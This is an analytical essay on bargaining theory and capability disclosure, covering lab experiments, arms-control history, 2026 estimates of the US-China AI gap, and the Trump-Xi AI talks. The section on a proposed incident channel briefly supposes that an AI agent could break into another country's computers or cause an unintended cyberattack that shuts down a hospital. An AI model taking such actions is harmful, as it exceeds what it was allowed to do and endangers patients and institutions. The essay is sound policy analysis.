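Quek also varied the players' information. Some pairs knew that war would cost both of them 2 points. In the other pairs, each player knew its own cost but thought that its opponent's could be any whole number from 0 to 4. The first ten rounds produced 347 outcomes, and the share that ended in war was as follows:

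| | Both costs known | Opponent's cost hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First demand binding | 17% | 23% |
| A can demand more later | 63% | 55% |

Overall, 59 per cent of games ended in war when A could change its demand and 20 per cent when it could not. Quek switched the rule after five rounds. War rose from 22 to 67 per cent between one round and the next when A gained the ability to change its demand, and fell from 63 to 25 per cent when A lost it. If the first stage ended peacefully and A could demand more, it did so 93 per cent of the time. Most wars happened in the first stage, as expected if B was fighting to avoid a worse deal later.

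Hiding the costs made no clear difference. War broke out in 39 per cent of games with hidden costs and 40 per cent with known costs. If this carried over to states, the institute would do better to help A and B enforce an agreement than to tell them about each other.

That conclusion would be too strong, because the players always knew both sides' exact strength. They were uncertain only about the cost of war, which Fey and Ramsay found much easier for negotiators to deal with. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. When the first demand was binding, hiding the costs raised the share of wars by 6 percentage points. If each game is treated as independent, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 6-point fall to an 18-point rise. Quek limits the result to settings where power is shifting and the hidden costs are not catastrophic.

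Hidden information mattered more in other experiments. Quek reviews economic research and finds that bargaining generally breaks down more often when one side knows something the other does not, although people often depart from what the models predict. He also describes an experiment in which the side favoured by the status quo got a better deal when information was private. That advantage resembles the benefit of the doubt that a weak B loses when the institute publishes B's strength.

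People can also be more willing to compromise than theory predicts. Suppose two players each know only their own strength, and either can force a fight. A player considering a settlement should realise that strong rivals will fight anyway, so its choice matters only against a weaker rival, which it could probably beat. By this reasoning, almost every player should fight. In experiments, players have fought much less often than that. Not knowing a rival's strength may therefore do less damage among real people than among perfectly rational ones, though students playing for about $20 are a poor guide to how a government would behave.

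The evidence on commitment is more consistent. In Tingley's experiments, bargaining broke down more often when players expected a longer future together, because changes in bargaining strength then mattered more. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) adds a historical case to its laboratory results. In 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which depended on imports. Japan's leaders knew their forces would soon grow weaker, and records of their meetings show that they quickly moved towards war. Twenty years earlier, Japan had accepted an inferior fleet under a treaty that limited its rival's advantage. In 1941 it again knew it was weaker, but saw no acceptable agreement that would stop its position from getting worse.

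### From ships and missiles to AI

The data centres used to train AI are the closest equivalent to battleships. A and B could count them and agree on a ratio, as the naval powers did, but the count would miss improvements in algorithms, just as counting silos missed the extra warheads.

Suppose states A and B agree to equal caps on computing power. A's researchers double what they get from each chip every 12 months, and B's do so every 18 months. After three years, A gets eight times as much from each chip and B gets four times as much, so A has twice B's effective computing power although neither has broken the agreement. A naval ratio could last for more than a decade because steel ships improved slowly. An AI agreement would need regular measurements of capability, or limits that changed with the technology.

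Even a fleet's strength could be partly hidden. In the 1930s Japan secretly developed a torpedo with a far longer range than American ones, and the US Navy did not understand how dangerous it was until well into the Second World War. Comparing the two fleets by tonnage would not have revealed it. Much more of an AI system's capability is hidden in this way, and even its owners may not fully know what it can do. Governments hold military exercises partly to find out what their own forces can do. Developers have to test their models for the same reason, and may discover a new ability months after training has finished.

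An estimate of AI capabilities also goes out of date faster than a count of ships. A navy that started the year ten battleships behind was still behind at the end of it, but a laboratory could lose a nine-month lead to one new method. The delegates in Vienna argued for years over a discrepancy of 150,000 soldiers, while the armies changed little. By the end of a similar argument about AI, both states would have replaced the systems in dispute.

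Competition over AI may therefore be more like a race to develop a new technology than a race to build more of an existing one. Emery-Xu and colleagues draw this distinction in their review of research on arms races, using the atomic bomb as their example of a new technology. The United States hurried partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would not succeed. This suggests that good information about a weak rival might have prevented the race.

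But the Americans did get that information before they finished. In late 1944 a US intelligence mission in Europe found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States was still at war with Japan and had already spent a great deal on the project, so a discovery that would have mattered in 1939 made very little difference. Similarly, the institute might persuade A not to start a dangerous project by showing that B was far behind, but find it much harder to persuade A to abandon one that was nearly complete.

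The historical record probably makes disclosure look more helpful than it is, because states that expect to agree have less reason to hide their capabilities. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Khrushchev, who had a weakness to conceal, refused. By 1972 the Soviet Union was strong enough to promise in a treaty not to interfere with American satellites. Soviet strength had made both the openness and the treaty acceptable, so the treaty doesn't show that openness leads to agreement.

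Satellites partly avoid this problem because the Soviet Union could not stop the Americans from using them. Its missile weakness became public without its consent, and the next few years brought the Cuban crisis and a larger arms race before any limits on missiles. That is a warning against exposing a weak rival, but those events had many other causes, and one case cannot show what would happen with AI. If A and B ever ask the institute to measure them, they will probably already be close to a deal. A successful treaty would then be poor evidence of how either government would have reacted to having the same nine-month gap published against its will.

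## What the United States and China know about each other's AI, and their talks of 2026

The United States and China have no institute that both trust to measure their AI, but each knows something about the other's. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone with enough chips can run and test them. American developers mostly keep their weights private and sell access. Several organisations in the United States and Britain compared American and Chinese models in 2026, and most put the Chinese models four to eight months behind.

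### Estimates of the gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best *closed* models, which developers do not release for download, by an average of four months.

This estimate measures the gap between open and closed models, not the gap between China and the United States. Epoch's data include closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and open American ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, the open-closed gap would disappear at once, even though no Chinese laboratory had improved. A Chinese company could also narrow the national gap with a closed model without changing the open-closed gap. In the spring of 2026 the two gaps were probably similar,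 because many of the strongest Chinese models were open. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, ahead of Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149.1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before Kimi K2.6, scored 153.5.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models only on hacking. Its July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reported that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The closed models were American, so this is closer to a comparison between the two countries than Epoch's. On 70 short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released in June, matched American models from February. On a longer simulated attack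 on a company's network, it got only as far as a model from the previous November. AISI cautioned that these results do not show whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests a wider range of skills. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. Its scoring method, which comes from educational testing, gives a model more credit for solving tasks that few other models can solve. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. DeepSeek's own test results put its model level with American models that were only two months old.

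CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of two later versions of Claude, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI does not publish.

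Later that month the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

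| Source | Models compared | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open and best closed, from any country | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | General | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | General | About 2 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and American models | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and American models | Cyber | 4 months |
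| UK AISI, July | Two open Chinese models and closed American ones | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the gap remains uncertain

Random error explains little of the disagreement. CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way. American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight months before its test, so 28 points equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests accounts for most of the difference between DeepSeek's estimate of two months and CAISI's estimate of eight.

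In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in reporting a small gap, but gaps of 3 per cent and eight months could both be accurate. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 2 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions, where both models got nearly everything right, but scored 34 points lower on PortBench. A newspaper could therefore report a small or a large gap between the two models by choosing which tests to average.

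Developers can also prepare for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies whose errors can make a model perform worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models on its own servers and reproducing some of the developers' published scores.

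Even careful evaluators get different scores from the same model. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent when CAISI tested it without a special prompt from Z.ai. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into an attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in CAISI's report and 24 per cent in the joint British and American report. UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

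Most of these estimates date a model by its release, which may come long after the laboratory finished it. Suppose the measured gap is eight months, but American laboratories release their models four months after finishing them and Chinese laboratories release theirs after one month. The true gap is then 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 months. If the delays are reversed, the gap is 8 + 1 − 4 = 5 months. Outsiders cannot rule out either case by testing released models.

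The two countries also reached similar scores with very different resources. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 2 points lower. Moonshot might overtake American companies once it had enough chips if it achieved this with better methods, but if it mostly learned from American models, it would always depend on them. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), three US agencies accused Chinese developers on 8 September of copying capabilities from American models by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that they depend on it.

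Estimates of the trend are even less stable. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, but ninth by mid-September. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap might grow to nine months, from between three and six, because the United States was making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American laboratories were guarding against distillation. It also noted that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese scores, so part of the apparent widening came from that change.

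### Whether both governments could believe the same number

Officials in Washington and Beijing can read most of these estimates, but that does not make the gap common knowledge. In 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that Chinese AI was 3 to 12 months behind. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) translated the report for Chinese readers, with an introduction that said it did not represent objective fact and should be read critically, as a way to learn how Americans think about Chinese AI. An American official could therefore be badly wrong to assume that a Chinese counterpart who has seen the number accepts it.

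China would also struggle to check CAISI's results. A Chinese institute can download GLM-5.2 and test it, but it cannot test the American models as CAISI did, because CAISI switched off some safeguards that are on in the public versions. The institute also cannot rerun PortBench, because CAISI keeps the questions secret. This secrecy protects the test, but a rival government must then take CAISI's word for the result. The joint test of Kimi K3 does not help much, since it shows that two allies can agree on an estimate, and China has no particular reason to trust either of them.

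The International AI Safety Report might be easier for both governments to accept. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and the United States and China were among the 30 countries that nominated experts to advise on its first edition, published in January 2025. It reviews published research, so it could give the two governments a shared account of what released models can do, but not of what either government is keeping back. Nominating an adviser also does not commit a government to believing the findings. The report is probably more useful as a shared account of the dangers, which a leading state can accept without learning anything that makes it less willing to compromise.

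Chinese officials and experts have said more in favour of sharing information about AI governance than about AI capabilities. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's government launched in October 2023, calls on countries to exchange information and cooperate on governing AI, but does not ask them to reveal how capable their systems are. It also objects to countries using technological monopolies to hold others back. In Venice in September 2024, the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western colleagues in calling for research into how to verify claims about AI safety, possibly including claims by states. Verifying such claims is closer to checking compliance with an agreement than to disclosing capabilities.

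China has reasons both to advertise its AI capabilities and to hide them. Chinese models that look strong make American export controls look futile, but may also provoke tighter ones. American officials have mixed motives too. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Bessent calling the United States "obviously" ahead and, in the same interview, describing Chinese models as dangerous. Both statements support his argument that American laboratories must stay at the frontier.

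The difference between a two-month and an eight-month American lead is large enough to matter in a negotiation. Suppose the winner of a race takes a prize of 100, each side loses 10 by racing, and the United States has a 60 per cent chance of winning with a two-month lead and 83 per cent with an eight-month lead. These percentages are invented, since nobody knows how much a month's lead improves the chance of winning. If Washington believes CAISI's estimate of eight months and Beijing believes DeepSeek's estimate of two, the United States wants at least 73 (83 minus 10) and China wants at least 30 (40 minus 10). Those demands add up to 103, more than the whole prize, so there is no bargaining range.

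If both governments believed the eight-month figure, China would accept as little as 7 and many deals would be possible, but none would be an equal split. If both believed the two-month figure, the United States would want at least 50, so an equal split would just be possible. An estimate that both governments trusted would therefore make some deal possible in either case, but it could rule out the terms China would find easiest to accept.

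Even a trusted estimate of the lead over China might not settle how large a lead is enough. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* discusses an argument by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. On that view, an eight-month lead allows twice as much caution as a four-month one, so a reliable estimate would be valuable even without a treaty. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

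Qian thinks the reason is partly psychological. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet Americans worry that China will catch up by generating more electricity, training more engineers or collecting more data. She argues that none of these advantages would let China overtake the United States during a limited slowdown, mainly because China lacks advanced chips. Her argument is persuasive about the near future, but it does not show that Americans are wrong to worry about the next decade. If she is right about why they worry, publishing another measurement of the gap would do little to make the United States more willing to slow down.

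### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026. During the first, in Beijing on 14 May, Bessent announced that the two countries would begin talks and draw up a protocol on best practices. Avcioglu (2026) reported that the protocol was meant to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Earlier that spring, Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to fix them. Both governments could want protection from hackers regardless of which country was ahead in AI.

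Before the second summit, in Washington in September, Trump wrote on social media that "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic. He added that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026). Berkowitz reported that, besides the incident channel, the two governments agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications and to hold a dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

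Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that to set up an incident channel, each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and employ technical staff to handle the warnings. He expected one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the channel to cover accidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an unintended cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

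Such warnings would reveal something about capability. If the United States told China that an unreleased American model had broken into a Chinese hospital's network, China would learn that the model existed and roughly how good it was at hacking. A state with a secret lead might hesitate to report an accident if doing so would reveal that lead, so the channel would be least reliable for the systems the other side knows least about. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in a crisis, but that its survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

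On 10 November Bessent said he expected the exchange of testing practices to cover advanced models before their release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as hoping that the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Such an exchange need not include test results, so it might not show either government which country was ahead.

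Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced their unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions. The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). It is unclear which military decisions the leaders meant, or whether they both think they have made a promise.

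Neither the announcements nor the reports of these meetings mention a cap on training, a limit on computing power or a right to inspect laboratories. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The United States was trying to widen its lead over China while discussing the risks of AI with it. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved.

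The two leaders planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In late November, AsiaOne expected that meeting to settle unresolved tariff issues (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

### Three conclusions from the same lead

Bessent said in May that the United States could hold these talks "because we are in the lead", and doubted that they would be the same if China were as far ahead. According to a report on the same interview carried by AsiaOne, he also attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead. Both claims are plausible, since a leader may feel safe enough to talk and a laggard may hope that rules will slow the leader down. But Bessent could not observe how either government would have behaved if China had been ahead. He also had to reassure a domestic audience that talking to China was not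 a sign of weakness.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, agrees that the United States leads. But VOA reported that he told a panel China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Soviet leaders seem to have made a similar calculation when they rejected Johnson's proposed freeze in 1964. McGuire also suggested that the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the present relationship allows.

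Trump has treated the American lead in AI as a reason to avoid new rules. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen he sounded more open, speaking of "joint guardrails" and moderate regulation for safety. But he also said the United States was leading "by a lot", and that he would not accept regulations that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". VOA reported that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

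The three men's readings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of agreement. Bessent could be right that the American lead made it comfortable to discuss a hotline, and Trump could still refuse a cap on development because it would reduce that lead. China could join a hotline for its own protection and still reject a cap that kept it behind. On this interpretation, the 2026 talks produced roughly what one would expect when the gap is known and moderate.

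A more precise measurement of the present gap would not remove the obstacle that McGuire describes, because he and the Trump administration already agree about who is ahead. Evidence about whether China could catch up would matter more. If both governments came to believe that chip controls would widen the gap to nine months and keep it there, China might accept limits on both sides to avoid falling further behind, as Japan did in 1922. It might instead decide that a promise from a much stronger United States would be worthless. The public evidence on the trend in the gap is too weak to persuade a government that is reluctant to believe it.

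### How much the talks can show

No estimate that both sides trusted appeared during the year, so the talks did not test how disclosure affects agreement. The published estimates changed over the year, but Bessent still insisted in November, as he had in May, that the United States had to keep its lead. The talks also did not stall when the gap seemed narrow or when it seemed to grow. This is slight evidence that the published estimates were not driving either government's position, though officials may have relied on intelligence that outsiders have not seen.

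Most of what is known about the two sides' motives comes from American officials speaking on American television. They would have reason to claim that American strength led China to negotiate even if it were false. Xi's reported words in Shenzhen concern shared risks and do not mention which country leads, so they do not support Bessent's explanation. They are also weak evidence against it, because a Chinese leader would be unlikely to say publicly that he was negotiating from weakness.

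The agreements were also of the kinds that depend least on which country is ahead, and Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Trade, the Iran crisis and the personal relationship between the two presidents may each have mattered more than any estimate of the gap in AI capabilities. Supporters and opponents of publishing such estimates could both have predicted a hotline, so its existence is not evidence for either side.

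The exchange of testing practices could eventually provide better evidence on whether transparency helps agreement. If the two countries move from comparing methods to comparing results for unreleased models, each will learn something about the other's strength that it could not learn from public tests. Observers could then see whether American and Chinese negotiators changed what they asked for, and whether a proposal to limit development became easier or harder to discuss.
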